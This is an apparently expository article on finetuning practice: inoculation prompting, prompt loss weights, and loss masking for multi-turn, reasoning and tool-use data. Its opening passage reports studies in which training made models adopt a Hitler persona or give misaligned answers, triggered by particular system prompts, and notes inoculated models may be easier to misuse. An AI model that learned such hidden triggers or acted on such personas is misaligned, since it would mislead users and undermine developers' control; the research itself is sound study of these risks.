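Inoculation can even strengthen a behaviour when a prompt triggers it. Dubiński and colleagues used a dataset with 90 answers that fit Hitler's biography. Training on it made GPT-4.1 identify as Hitler in 31% of responses to questions in a particular format. They also trained ten models on this data with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without a system prompt, seven of the ten identified as Hitler in at most 1% of responses. With the training prompt, the rate was close to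 100%, and the prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also triggered the behaviour. A differently worded inoculation prompt worked much better, and only prompts very close to it triggered the persona.

Two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested became more likely to misbehave when told to. An inoculated model may therefore be easier to misuse once released.

Another drawback is that the model may tie wanted behaviour, as well as unwanted behaviour, to the training prompt. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem with a small set of clean examples, which show the wanted behaviour without the unwanted one. The team repeated these examples, which made up 5% of the data, until they filled 25% of the training positions, and paired them with varied prompts that didn't request the unwanted behaviour. All other examples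 kept the inoculation prompt.

Across six combinations of model and behaviour, this reduced unwanted behaviour under unrelated prompts and, on average, preserved more of the wanted behaviour than ordinary inoculation. Models that saw the clean examples equally often, but always with the inoculation prompt, did worse, so repetition alone didn't explain the gain.

### Why the training prompt has this effect

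Tan and colleagues propose that an inoculation prompt makes the unwanted behaviour less surprising, so the model has less to learn from it. This follows from the SFT loss, whose upward push on the correct token, 1 − p, shrinks as the token's probability p rises. Suppose a Spanish response starts with "Hola", and the model gives this token a probability of 0.01 after an ordinary prompt and 0.9 after "You always speak in Spanish". The push is then 0.99 without the instruction and 0.1 with it. Capital letters remain unexpected, so the model still learns them.

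The importance of the prompt's meaning and Wichers and colleagues' correlation both fit this explanation. Tan and colleagues tested it by teaching a model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish. Afterwards, "You are Bob" worked about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish. A similar association between Alice and capital letters had a weaker effect, so the explanation is incomplete. It also doesn't explain why one of Wichers and colleagues' best inoculation prompts worked. That prompt was an example of a cheating program, and it hadn't made the original model cheat.

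Surprise can't explain Lyu and colleagues' result either, because their minimal prompt doesn't ask for anything unsafe. A second mechanism probably contributes. Because the loss measures the model's behaviour only under the training prompts, the model can learn behaviour that depends partly on features of those prompts, such as a system message, a code format or the subject of fish. This would explain why safety falls most under the training template, and why inoculated behaviour returns under prompts with similar wording.

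Dependence on context isn't enough by itself, though. If it were, any distinctive prompt would confine the unwanted behaviour, but Tan and colleagues' meaningless string did not.

An experiment by Dubiński and colleagues suggests that the two mechanisms interact. They asked GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, then finetuned it on those answers with the same instruction. Under that instruction, 11.6% of the finetuned model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's wrong answers. Only the model trained on the other model's answers was also misaligned under similar or opposite instructions. Training on less surprising data thus made the instruction a weaker and narrower trigger for misalignment. However, training Qwen3-32B on its own answers didn't substantially help in a related test.

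### When to match and when not to

These results are compatible with the advice to use the same template in training and in use, because that advice matters most for the tokens that mark turns. In Lyu and colleagues' main comparison, both prompts used Llama's instruction markers, and only the system message changed. A developer can follow their strategy and still match every role marker and end token, so the strategy doesn't cause the faults that accidental template errors do.

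Changing the prompt's text between training and testing can make a finetuned model less accurate than the untuned one. Lyu and colleagues trained Llama with the Alpaca template, and its mathematics accuracy was 34.0% when tested with the same template. With a bare text prompt, its accuracy was 6.1%, compared with 15.3% for the untuned model. A model deliberately trained and used with different prompts therefore needs to be tested for the wanted skill as well as for safety.

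The choice of prompt text should depend on where the developer wants a behaviour to appear. A skill that users need everywhere should be trained under varied prompts, including prompts like those used in deployment. If the same examples also contain an unwanted behaviour, a prompt that asks for that behaviour, called an inoculation prompt, can help keep it out of ordinary conversations. Dymkiewicz and colleagues found that placing bad examples under ordinary prompts substantially increased the unwanted behaviour, while placing clean examples under the inoculation prompt did little harm. Developers can therefore be cautious about which examples they treat as clean.

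## Whether to train on the prompt as well as the response

Training prompts affect what a model learns even when the loss mask excludes them. A developer can also include prompt tokens in the loss, so that the model learns to predict what users write. Masking prompts became standard before anyone had carefully compared it with the alternatives. Comparisons published since 2024 suggest that masking isn't always best, but the benefit of changing it is easy to overstate.

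### Why mask the prompt, and why not

A finished assistant writes only responses, so training it to write the user's messages as well seems pointless. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* adds that loss on the prompt wastes training signal and can make the model memorise prompts instead of learning to answer them. Hugging Face warns that a model trained on every token learns to autocomplete users' queries. Real prompts also contain typing errors, insults and private details that developers don't want the model to reproduce.

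The case for training on the prompt is clearest when the responses are very short. If each of 1,000 examples has a ten-token response, a model trained only on the responses sees 10,000 tokens and may memorise them after a few passes. The prompts might add another 300,000 tokens. Predicting them is the same task as pretraining, on text from the relevant field, and fitting them too can keep the model from overfitting the responses.

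Masking the prompt also affects how well the model predicts prompts. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues, 2025) measured the probabilities models gave to text from the Tülu 2 dataset before and after ordinary SFT. The prompts became less probable, while the probability of the responses hardly changed except in Mistral 7B. The team suspects that this makes models worse at understanding instructions, but the measurement doesn't establish that.

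### The prompt loss weight

A developer doesn't have to choose between ignoring the prompt and treating it like the response. A prompt loss weight w, usually between 0 and 1, multiplies the loss on each prompt token. With P prompt tokens and R response tokens, the loss for one example is

$$L = \frac{w \sum_{t \in \text{prompt}} \ell_t + \sum_{t \in \text{response}} \ell_t}{wP + R},$$

and the response holds a share R / (wP + R) of the total weight. Suppose the prompt is a 300-token passage with a question, and the response is a ten-token answer.

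| Prompt loss weight | Total weight of the prompt | Total weight of the response | Response's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 10 | 3% |
| 0.1 | 30 | 10 | 25% |
| 0.01 | 3 | 10 | 77% |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 100% |

If the lengths were reversed, the response would have 97% of the weight even at w = 1. In Flan V2, where the average prompt is eleven times as long as the average response, the response would have about 8% at w = 1.

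These shares are based only on token counts, but less probable tokens produce larger gradients. Chatterjee and colleagues found that base models give prompts lower probabilities than responses, so at full prompt weight the ten-token answer probably has even less than 3% of the influence.

### Early results with long prompts and short answers

Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, compared masking the prompt (weight 0) with training on it at full weight (weight 1). They call the second method Instruction Modelling, and it computes the loss on every prompt and response token except the template's markers. The table shows results for Llama 2 7B on seven datasets, most of them subsets that earlier projects had selected from larger collections. The task average covers 18 conventional benchmarks, and the win rate is the percentage of AlpacaEval comparisons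 with DaVinci003 that the model won, as judged by GPT-4. Each pair gives the score at weight 0, then at weight 1.

| Training data | Examples | Task average | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpagasus Alpaca | 5,305 | 45.3 / 47.5 | 16.3 / 19.5 |
| Alpagasus Dolly, small | 2,996 | 46.6 / 49.0 | 13.4 / 15.1 |
| Alpagasus Dolly, large | 9,229 | 45.5 / 48.0 | 21.5 / 30.8 |
| Less Tydiqa | 13,533 | 48.2 / 48.7 | 5.1 / 10.1 |
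| Less MMLU Chat | 13,533 | 47.2 / 47.8 | 4.4 / 9.8 |
| Less BBH ICL | 13,533 | 48.3 / 49.2 | 36.2 / 44.2 |
| LIMA | 1,030 | 48.8 / 49.6 | 33.1 / 32.9 |

Full prompt loss raised the task average in all seven cases and the win rate in six. But the untuned model had a task average of 49.3, so in most cases the prompt loss only reduced the damage that finetuning did to existing skills. The paper's headline improvement of over 100% on AlpacaEval is the rise from 4.4 to 9.8. Both models are poor assistants, since Meta's chat version of Llama 2 7B won 79% of its comparisons.

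Shi and colleagues also found larger gains where prompts were long relative to responses. Tülu 2, whose prompts are about half as long as its responses, benefited less than a collection of scientific tasks whose prompts are almost 25 times as long as the responses. When they drew samples of different sizes from Tülu 2 and kept the ratio of prompt length to response length at about ten, the gain was larger with fewer examples. A small dataset apparently isn't enough by itself, since LIMA, which is the smallest in the table and has long responses, showed no improvement in win rate.

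Their explanation is that prompt loss reduces overfitting. After training on LIMA, the model trained with full prompt loss had a higher loss on the training responses than the model trained with the prompt masked (1.45 against 1.37), but a lower loss on responses from Tülu 2 (1.17 against 1.32). In all seven cases, its answers to the training prompts also shared less wording with the training responses. A penalty for moving away from the original model, another common way to limit overfitting, preserved the task scores but almost entirely kept the model from learning to chat.

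### Weights between 0 and 1

OpenAI's finetuning service once had a prompt loss weight with a default of 0.01. According to its documentation, the setting could stabilise training when responses were short. The company removed it in January 2024 without giving a reason. Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024) tested prompt loss weights in *Instruction Fine-Tuning* with their own implementation, using ten weights from 0 to 1, two early Llama models and three versions of the Alpaca dataset.

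In two of the versions, the responses were three and eight times as long as the prompts on average. To make a version with short responses, Huerta-Enochian and Ko turned most of the examples around, so that the model received an answer and had to guess the question. Responses in this version averaged 15 tokens and prompts 179. They then fitted a curve to the scores on 13 benchmarks:

$$\text{score} = 0.781 - 4.284\,(w^{0.301} - 0.652)^2.$$

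The score peaks at a prompt weight of about 0.24, which at these lengths gives the response a quarter of the total weight. For the two versions with long responses, prompt weight and score showed no significant relationship. However, the statistical model could not be fitted properly to those results, which weakens them as evidence of no effect.

The peak at 0.24 comes from averaging benchmarks that favored different weights. On three multiple-choice tests and one short-answer test, the best weights were between 0.01 and 0.1, and the choice of weight changed scores by less than two points. On the two benchmarks with long, open-ended answers, scores kept rising until the weight was close to 1, gaining around 20 points in total. Before averaging, Huerta-Enochian and Ko rescaled every benchmark so that its worst run scored 0 and its best scored 1, so a two-point change on one benchmark could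 count as much as a 20-point change on another.

The reversed examples also make the result harder to interpret, because their prompts consist mostly of text that an AI assistant had written as an answer. Training on those prompts teaches the model to write long answers, which could explain the large gain on open-ended benchmarks. Prompts written by users might not have this effect. Reversed versions of two other datasets, UltraFeedback and Dolly, produced a similar curve but have the same limitation. With the original versions, performance rose only weakly with prompt weight.

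OpenAI's explanation for the benefit was not supported, because small prompt weights made the training loss fluctuate more than masking did. Huerta-Enochian and Ko instead propose two effects that limit overfitting. Small weights kept the finetuned model closer to the base model, while larger ones reduced memorisation. When given the training prompts, models trained with prompt weights up to about 0.1 reproduced most of the short training responses, and models trained with higher weights reproduced less of them.

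The study also compared prompt loss with four other ways of limiting overfitting, such as randomly switching off parts of the network during training. Prompt loss did best on the rescaled average, but the methods were practically tied on the plain average. Each setting had only one training run, so some of these small differences may be due to chance.

### A grid of 525 models

Chatterjee and colleagues varied the weight on the response as well as the prompt, an approach they call Weighted Instruction Tuning. Each weight could be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, which gives 35 settings when the case where both are 0 is left out. They trained five models of one to eight billion parameters with every setting on each of three datasets, producing 525 finetuned models. The datasets were LIMA, a cleaned version of Alpaca and 150,000 examples from Tülu 2. Their main measure was the average score on five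 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, chat and instruction following.

The standard setting, with a prompt weight of 0 and a response weight of 1, was not the best for any of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. On average, the best setting scored 6.55% higher than the standard one in relative terms. (One entry in the published table appears to be miscalculated, and correcting it would raise the average to about 6.8%.) Six combinations gained more than 10%, and the other nine gained less than 5%.

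This figure greatly overstates the gain a developer should expect. For each combination, the team picked the best of 35 settings using the same benchmarks on which it reported the gain, then compared it with a single run of the standard setting. Even if the weights had no effect and every difference came from chance, the best run would beat the standard run 34 times out of 35.

The grid itself contains a way to estimate the noise. When the prompt weight is 0, changing the response weight from 1 to 0.2 only divides the whole loss by five. The optimisers that most people use for finetuning, Adam and its variants, largely cancel such a change. Adam moves each weight in proportion to

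$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \epsilon},$$

where m is a running average of the gradient, v is a running average of its square, and ε is a tiny constant. Dividing the loss by five divides both m and √v by five, so the step stays almost the same.

The paper gives a weight decay and a learning-rate schedule but doesn't name the optimiser. The scores are what one would expect from Adam. Averaged over the 15 combinations, the masked runs scored 43.9, 44.7, 44.5, 44.6 and 44.3 with response weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, respectively. With plain gradient descent, a response weight of 0.2 would have acted like cutting the learning rate to a fifth, and one would expect a clearer trend.

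So the five masked runs for each combination are nearly repeats of one experiment. Yet the best of the other four beat the standard run in all 15 combinations, by an average of 1.9%. If the runs were equivalent, the standard one would have only about a 4% chance of losing every time, so the scale of the loss may have a slight effect. Either way, the 1.9% does not come from training on the prompt. In seven of the 15 combinations, the best of all 35 settings was one of these masked runs.

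Two settings with the same ratio of prompt weight to response weight should give nearly the same training. Llama 3.2 1B gained 14.8% on Alpaca with both weights at 1, one of the largest gains in the study. With both weights at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, it gained between 0.7% and 3.0%, so the 14.8% gain looks like a chance result from one run.

Applying one setting to every combination is a fairer test. In the published scores, a prompt weight of 0.2 and a response weight of 1 give an average gain of 1.8% over the standard setting, with nine combinations improving and six getting worse. Chatterjee and colleagues also report a result that is less affected by choosing the best-scoring setting. When they took the best SFT setting for each combination and continued with preference optimisation, the gain over the standard setting shrank to 2.44%.

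### Effects too large to be noise

The average gain is small, but prompt loss changed some models a great deal. The table shows the range of average scores for the two largest models in the study, comparing the five masked runs with the 25 runs that trained on both prompt and response.

| Model | Dataset | Prompt masked | Prompt and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Tülu 2 | 62.2–64.7 | 45.8–60.0 |
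| Mistral 7B | Alpaca, cleaned | 48.3–54.5 | 59.2–64.0 |
| Mistral 7B | LIMA | 51.5–53.0 | 49.4–52.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | Tülu 2 | 52.6–54.8 | 56.2–62.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | Alpaca, cleaned | 51.9–53.4 | 50.0–59.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | LIMA | 45.5–49.9 | 46.8–50.5 |

The two ranges don't overlap in three of the six rows. Training on the prompt clearly helped Mistral on Alpaca and clearly hurt it on Tülu 2, but it helped Llama on Tülu 2. The choice made little difference to either model on LIMA. A developer who tested only one of these combinations could become confident in a general rule that is wrong.

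The ratio of prompt length to response length can't explain this pattern. Huerta-Enochian and Ko count an average of 21 tokens per prompt and 163 per response in the cleaned Alpaca data, so the response holds 89% of the weight even with full prompt loss. They considered the prompt weight safe to ignore for this kind of dataset, yet Mistral's largest gain came from it.

Chatterjee and colleagues looked for dataset properties that predict the best prompt weight. They report a rank correlation of 0.5 between that weight and the ratio of response length to prompt length, meaning that the best weight tended to be higher when responses were longer relative to prompts. This contradicts the 2024 studies but is hardly evidence against them. With only three datasets and no ties, a rank correlation can only be -1, -0.5, 0.5 or 1, so 0.5 is the weakest positive result possible.

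The grid also includes models trained only on prompts, the reverse of An and colleagues' response tuning. After prompt-only training on Tülu 2, Llama 3 8B averaged 52 to 53, compared with 54.1 after ordinary SFT and 38.0 without tuning. Prompt-only training on Alpaca lowered its score to between 25 and 30. So the prompts in a large, varied dataset can provide a lot of useful training signal. But they don't replace the responses, because prompt-only training on Tülu 2 didn't improve the models' results on AlpacaEval, which compares whole answers.

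### Three more recent cases

The SmolLM3 team compared training with and without the loss on user turns. Masking user turns improved most results by only a few points, with the largest effect on IFEval. Hugging Face suggests that the model trained with masking was less likely to restate the prompt and so followed the constraints more closely. The small effect elsewhere is unsurprising because context made up less than a third of the tokens in the early SmolLM3 mixture.

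Hugging Face's IFEval result conflicts with that of Chatterjee and colleagues, who found that the best prompt weight for IFEval averaged 0.48, higher than for any of their other benchmarks. Their figure comes from picking the best of many noisy runs, while Hugging Face's comparison covers one model and one data mixture. Neither is enough to establish how prompt loss affects instruction following in general.

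Training on the prompt as well as the response gave slightly better results in a study of African languages. Ogundepo, Oladipo and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning for African Languages*, finetuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 30,000 synthetic mathematics problems in nine languages. They tested it on 250 questions in each of seven languages, including English and French, and used GPT-4o to judge the answers.

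| Test language | Prompt masked | Prompt and response |
|---|---|---|
| Yoruba | 19.6 | 25.6 |
| Igbo | 23.6 | 22.0 |
| Hausa | 32.8 | 32.4 |
| Swahili | 50.8 | 54.4 |
| Zulu | 21.6 | 24.0 |
| English | 69.2 | 65.6 |
| French | 53.2 | 51.6 |
| Average | 38.7 | 39.4 |

Ogundepo and colleagues conclude that masking gives worse results for these languages, and suggest that the extra loss helps the model understand them. This is plausible, since a prompt in Yoruba is also a sample of a language the model has rarely seen. It also fits the decline in English and French, because the model already knew both and neither was in the training data. But the study has one training run per setting, and prompt loss helped in only three of the five African languages. The two five-language averages differ by 2.1 points (31.8 against 29.7), and with 250 questions per language, the standard error of that difference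 is roughly two points.

Some developers now train on the prompt by default. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) describes iLLaDA, an eight-billion-parameter diffusion language model, which learns to fill in randomly hidden tokens instead of predicting the next one. Developers of earlier models of this kind hid only response tokens during SFT, but iLLaDA's developers hid tokens anywhere in the prompt or response, as in pretraining. They trained for 12 passes over about 25 billion tokens and also changed other parts of the recipe, so we can't tell from the model's performance whether the prompt loss helped.

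### When the choice matters

For ordinary chat data with long responses, masking the prompt is a reasonable default, mainly because no alternative has been reliably better. It can still hurt performance, as the results for Mistral on Alpaca show. A developer with the compute for one extra run could try a prompt weight of 0.1 or 0.2.

The choice deserves more attention when the model reads a long passage and gives a short answer, for example a category, a name or a multiple-choice letter. Here the response's share of the total weight is a more useful guide than the prompt weight itself. To give the response a share s, set

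$$w = \frac{R\,(1 - s)}{P\,s}.$$

With 300 prompt tokens and ten response tokens, a prompt weight of 0.033 gives the response half of the total loss weight, and a prompt weight of 0.1 gives it one quarter. The share of one quarter matches the peak in Huerta-Enochian and Ko's experiment, so prompt weights between 0.033 and 0.1 are a sensible place to start, though their reversed examples are unusual data. Full prompt weight is riskier here, because 97% of the loss weight goes to text that the model will never have to write.

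The content of the prompts matters as well as their length. Prompt loss makes more sense if the prompts contain something the model should learn, such as a rare language or a company's technical documents. For example, Davidson and colleagues' method of teaching facts through user messages works only if the loss includes the prompt. If the prompts contain private or abusive text, masking them is safer. Developers face a similar choice about other text that the model reads but doesn't write, such as tool output.

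Anyone comparing prompt weights should choose the weight on one set of questions and report the result on another. It also helps to repeat the standard run a few times first to see how much the scores vary. In Chatterjee and colleagues' grid, masked runs of Mistral on Alpaca that should have been nearly identical differed by as much as six points, which is more than most of the reported gains from training on the prompt.

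## Masking in multi-turn, reasoning and tool-use data

In a longer conversation, text that the model reads but doesn't write also appears after the opening prompt. One training sequence may contain several user messages and answers, reasoning before each answer, tool calls and their results. The developer has to choose a mask value for each segment.

Suppose a user asks about the weather in Oslo, the assistant looks it up with a tool, and the user then asks a follow-up question. The table gives the mask values when all assistant turns count toward the loss and when only the last one does. The final column shows what the model can still read when it answers the follow-up, under a rule that many chat templates apply.

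| Segment | Text | Mask, all turns | Mask, last turn only | Available for the last answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User message | What's the weather in Oslo? | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Reasoning | I need current data. | 1 | 0 | no |
| Tool call | weather("Oslo") | 1 | 0 | yes |
| Tool result | 4 °C, rain | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Answer | It's 4 °C and raining. | 1 | 0 | yes |
| User message | Do I need an umbrella? | 0 | 0 | yes |
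| Reasoning | It's raining, so yes. | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Answer | Yes, take one. | 1 | 1 | (being written) |

When all turns count toward the loss, the token that closes the tool call also gets a loss mask value of 1, because the model has to stop there for the surrounding program to run the tool. *TriPhysBench* (2026), which trains an agent to solve physics problems, uses the same scheme. It also distinguishes the loss mask from the attention mask, which determines which tokens the model can attend to.

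### How software finds the assistant's tokens

After the template turns the messages into one string, the software must identify which parts the assistant wrote. A simple method searches the tokens for the marker that opens an assistant turn and sets the loss mask to 1 for everything from there to the next user marker. If the tokenizer splits the marker differently inside a conversation than on its own, as with the bracket in the Llama 2 format, the search finds nothing and every token gets a 0. If the template gives tool results their own role and the method ends a span only at a user marker, the tool results also get a 1.

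NVIDIA instead splits the rendered text back into chunks, labels each with its role and then tokenizes them. Its guide lists a mismatch between the tokenizer and the template as a common error.

Software can also find an answer's tokens by rendering the conversation with and without that answer and taking the extra tokens. This works only if the longer version begins with an exact copy of the shorter one. According to *chat template utils*, a guide to Hugging Face's finetuning library TRL, the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 templates fail this condition because they omit the reasoning block from all assistant turns except the last, so adding a turn changes the text of the one before. TRL's replacement template always includes the block, which keeps the earlier text unchanged, but the training text then differs from what the original template produces in use.

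TRL's option to train only on assistant messages uses a pair of "generation" tags in the template, which mark where the assistant's text begins and ends but print nothing. The option fails if the template lacks these tags. *SFTTrainerflags blocks assistant_only_loss=True*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, lists other conditions, including the format of the dataset. At the time of the thread, TRL also blocked the option for models that can process images, even if the training data was only text. Truncating a long conversation to a maximum length may remove all the assistant's tokens.

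*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes how an SFT run can fail when the template lacks the tags needed for assistant-only training, as Qwen3.5's did. Some versions of TRL stopped with an error, while others produced an all-zero mask. With the all-zero mask, the run continued but the model learned nothing. The Qwen team had rejected requests to add the tags because it considered masking the job of the training software.

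Verma checks for this fault by adding up the mask before training and stopping if the total is zero. A two-line edit that puts the tags around the assistant's text fixes it. Like Strozzi, Verma also recommends printing one example with its mask, in this case to confirm that tool results are excluded from the loss. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* now describes a function that supplies a corrected template where one is needed.

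Verma warns that the loss curve may look normal while this happens. If every example has an empty mask, though, the loss should be zero or undefined, because there are no tokens to average. A smoothly falling loss is more likely if only some examples have empty masks, or if the software mistakenly trains on every token. The check should therefore count the trained tokens in each example separately, since one good example is enough to make the total for a batch positive.

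### All assistant turns or only the last

For ordinary chat without reasoning, computing the loss on every assistant turn uses computation more efficiently than computing it on only the last turn. Each answer depends only on the tokens before it, so one pass through a ten-turn conversation gives the same total loss as ten examples that each end at a different answer and count only that answer (Goru, Mehta and Jain, 2025, *Efficient Single-Pass Training for Multi-Turn Reasoning*). Using only the last turn leaves the other nine answers out of the loss. That can still make sense if the earlier answers are worse, for example because the user spends the conversation correcting them.

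There is little direct evidence on whether to compute the loss on all turns or only the final one. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of research on multi-turn conversation, cites a 2024 study in which computing it on all turns gave more coherent output and more efficient training. But the method also added a second term to the loss, so the gains may not come from the choice of turns alone.

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) reports that splitting an agent's trajectories into prompt-response pairs worked better than training on whole trajectories with the loss on all assistant tokens. The final dataset had only 181 pairs. Both methods train on every response, so any real difference must come from something else, such as how much weight each response gets.

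*Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two versions of a JetBrains model finetuned from the same base model and data mix. The version that answers directly is trained on every assistant turn, while the version that reasons first is trained only on the last one, including its reasoning. To use more of each conversation, the developers turn it into up to five examples that end at successive answers.

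### Reasoning from earlier turns

Many templates save space by deleting the reasoning from earlier turns when a new user message arrives. In the Oslo example, the model generates "I need current data" before it calls the tool, but the template has removed that sentence by the time the model answers the umbrella question.

No ordinary training sequence can match how the model is used on both turns. If the developer applies the template to the whole conversation, the template removes the first turn's reasoning, and a loss on all turns then teaches the model to call the tool without reasoning first. If the developer keeps that reasoning, the model learns to answer the second question with the earlier reasoning in its context, where it won't be in use.

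NVIDIA's recipe creates a separate sequence at each user turn. In the example, one sequence ends with the weather answer and includes its reasoning, while the other ends with the umbrella answer and omits the earlier reasoning. Reasoning between tool calls stays until a new user message arrives. With this splitting, the mask should include only the newest turn of each sequence in the loss. Otherwise the model also trains on the earlier answers without their reasoning, and does so several times.

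Splitting repeats the early part of the conversation in every sequence. Goru and colleagues avoid this by putting two copies of each answer into a single sequence. One copy is for training and can attend to the reasoning. The other serves as history for later turns and can't attend to the reasoning. The table shows the rules for turn i.

| Segment | What it can attend to | Position numbers continue from | Mask |
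|---|---|---|---|
| User message i | earlier user messages and history copies | history copy i − 1 | 0 |
| Reasoning i | the same, plus user message i | user message i | 1 |
| Training copy of answer i | the same, plus user message i and reasoning i | reasoning i | 1 |
| History copy of answer i | the same, plus user message i | user message i | 0 |

Tokens in every segment can also attend to earlier tokens in the same segment. The method needs a second copy of the answer because the first copy's internal representation contains information from the reasoning, which later turns could pick up even if the reasoning itself were hidden from them. The history copy's position numbers continue directly from the user's message, as they will in use.

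Goru and colleagues calculate that, for N turns with segments of similar length, the cost of attention grows with N³ when the conversation is split and with N² in a single pass. The advantage is smaller for typical reasoning data. Suppose each of ten turns has 100 tokens of user text, 1,000 of reasoning and 200 of answer. Splitting then processes 26,500 tokens in total, compared with 15,000 for the single pass. But attention compares tokens in pairs, and one sequence of 15,000 tokens has about three times as many pairs as the ten shorter sequences together. The method therefore needs software that skips the forbidden pairs. (The published formula for the sequence length counts the reasoning twice instead of the answer, apparently by mistake.)

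The third option is to keep all the reasoning in the training sequence, as the SmolLM3 team did according to Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025). This requires no repeated text or special attention mask, and the loss can include every turn. The training format matches actual use only if the application also keeps the reasoning.

Applications increasingly keep reasoning from earlier turns. According to *Think or Remember* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 strips this reasoning, while Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 keep it by default. OpenAI also switched to keeping it by default with GPT-5.6. Qwen3.6 keeps only the reasoning since the latest user message unless the developer turns on a setting.

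Keeping the reasoning seems to help most with tool use. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) found that doing so raised reasoning models' scores on a multi-turn tool-calling benchmark by about 2 to 5%. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports that MiniMax-M2 did worse on agent tasks, especially search and software engineering, when its developers removed earlier reasoning. That model was designed to carry its reasoning forward, so removing it also created a mismatch with that design.

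The benefit of keeping earlier reasoning is less clear elsewhere. In *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026), keeping it lowered Qwen3.8-Flash's average result on three of four conversation tasks, including persuading people to donate, and improved it only in bargaining. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) found that writing reasoning mattered much more than keeping it. Qwen3-8B wrote about 3,600 characters of new reasoning per turn when its old reasoning was available, compared with 8,300 when it wasn't.

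These experiments changed what the model could read at inference, not how developers prepared the SFT data. They don't show that one training format is best, so a developer should first decide whether the application will keep earlier reasoning and then prepare the data to match.

### Training on tool output

The usual reason for masking tool results is that a model trained to predict them may invent a result instead of calling the tool. Verma warns that a web agent could make up page contents and confirmation screens this way. Some evidence supports masking. In *AgentMath*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2025) trained a model to solve mathematics problems by running code. Adding what they call selective feedback masking to SFT raised accuracy on AIME competition problems from 58.6% to 60.5% for one year and from 50.8% to 53.3% for the next.

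Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, instead trained agents that work in a computer terminal to predict the terminal's output as well as their own text. A weight λ multiplies the loss on the terminal's output (observations), just as a prompt loss weight multiplies the loss on the prompt. The agent's own text (actions), which includes its reasoning, always counts in full. The standard method sets λ to 0, and their main alternative sets it to 1. Both mask the prompt.

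Qwen3 models with four and eight billion parameters were finetuned on 50,000 trajectories, in which observations made up about 45% of the tokens. Each model then went through the same reinforcement learning on other tasks, without any loss on observations. The models were tested on Terminal-Bench 2.0, with 16 attempts at each of its 89 terminal tasks. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded and the percentage of tasks solved at least once.

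| Model | SFT loss on | After SFT, 1 attempt | After SFT, 16 attempts | After RL, 1 attempt | After RL, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | actions | 4.5 | 16.9 | 5.6 | 18.0 |
| 4B | actions and observations | 4.4 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 19.1 |
| 8B | actions | 9.2 | 24.7 | 12.3 | 23.6 |
| 8B | actions and observations | 7.9 | 22.5 | 11.0 | 27.0 |

After SFT, the two 4B models performed almost equally, and the 8B model trained on observations did slightly worse than its counterpart. Neither size showed the feared collapse. One likely reason is that the surrounding program takes over and inserts the real output when the agent finishes its turn, so the agent has little opportunity to invent any.

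After reinforcement learning, the 4B model that had been trained on observations solved more tasks than the one that had not, at every number of attempts. The 8B model trained on observations solved fewer tasks with a single attempt but more with 16. Training on observations also raised single-attempt success for both sizes on 225 code-editing tasks unlike those in the training data, from 9.7% to 13.9% for 4B and from 12.7% to 14.2% for 8B.

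These gains are modest. The 8B model's lead at 16 attempts is 24 solved tasks to 21, and the published error estimates cover variation between attempts but not between training runs. The trend across values of λ makes chance a less likely explanation. After reinforcement learning, the share of tasks the 8B model solved in eight attempts was 21.0% with λ at 0, 21.3% at 0.05, 22.5% at 0.25 and 23.6% at 1.

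To explain the effect, Zhang and colleagues compared the gradients from action tokens and observation tokens. These pointed in similar directions at the start of SFT, with a cosine similarity of 0.83, but were almost unrelated within 20 updates. From then on, training on actions did not help the model predict observations, and the model ended up worse at predicting them than before finetuning. Chatterjee and colleagues found much the same for masked prompts.

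The model trained on both also kept more variety in the later parts of its commands, such as options and file paths, so repeated attempts covered more alternatives. Raising the other model's sampling temperature to produce equally varied output didn't close the gap.

It is less certain that the benefit comes from learning what commands do. Pairing actions with observations from other trajectories lowered the 8B model's single-attempt success after SFT from 7.9% to 3.7%, so training on false consequences is harmful. But replacing the observations with unrelated computer logs left it at 7.9%. The team reports this control only after SFT. If the model trained on unrelated logs also improved more in reinforcement learning, the benefit might come just from predicting more text, which can limit overfitting as prompt loss does.

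For an agent that won't go through reinforcement learning, these results give no reason to stop masking tool output. A developer who plans reinforcement learning and can run several attempts per task has more reason to try a small λ. In the 8B experiment, a λ of 0.25 barely reduced performance after SFT and gave more than half of the later gain at eight attempts.

### Faulty steps as context

Recorded trajectories often reach the right result only after mistakes, such as a malformed tool call. Training on these mistakes teaches the model to repeat them. Deleting them removes the examples of recovery, which the model needs because it will also make mistakes. Several teams therefore keep the faulty step in the sequence but set its loss mask to 0. The mistake and the resulting error message stay in the context, and the model trains only on what comes next.

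*SWE-Lego* (2026) tested this on agents that fix bugs in real software. It searched the terminal output for error messages and masked the agent's step that caused each one, except when the error came from reproducing a bug or running tests, since a good programmer causes those errors on purpose. The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Verified problems solved, with and without a training schedule that moves from easy to hard trajectories.

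| Model | Schedule | Faulty steps trained | Faulty steps masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | easy to hard | 40.2 | 42.2 |
| 8B | ordinary | 39.4 | 41.8 |
| 32B | easy to hard | 50.4 | 52.6 |
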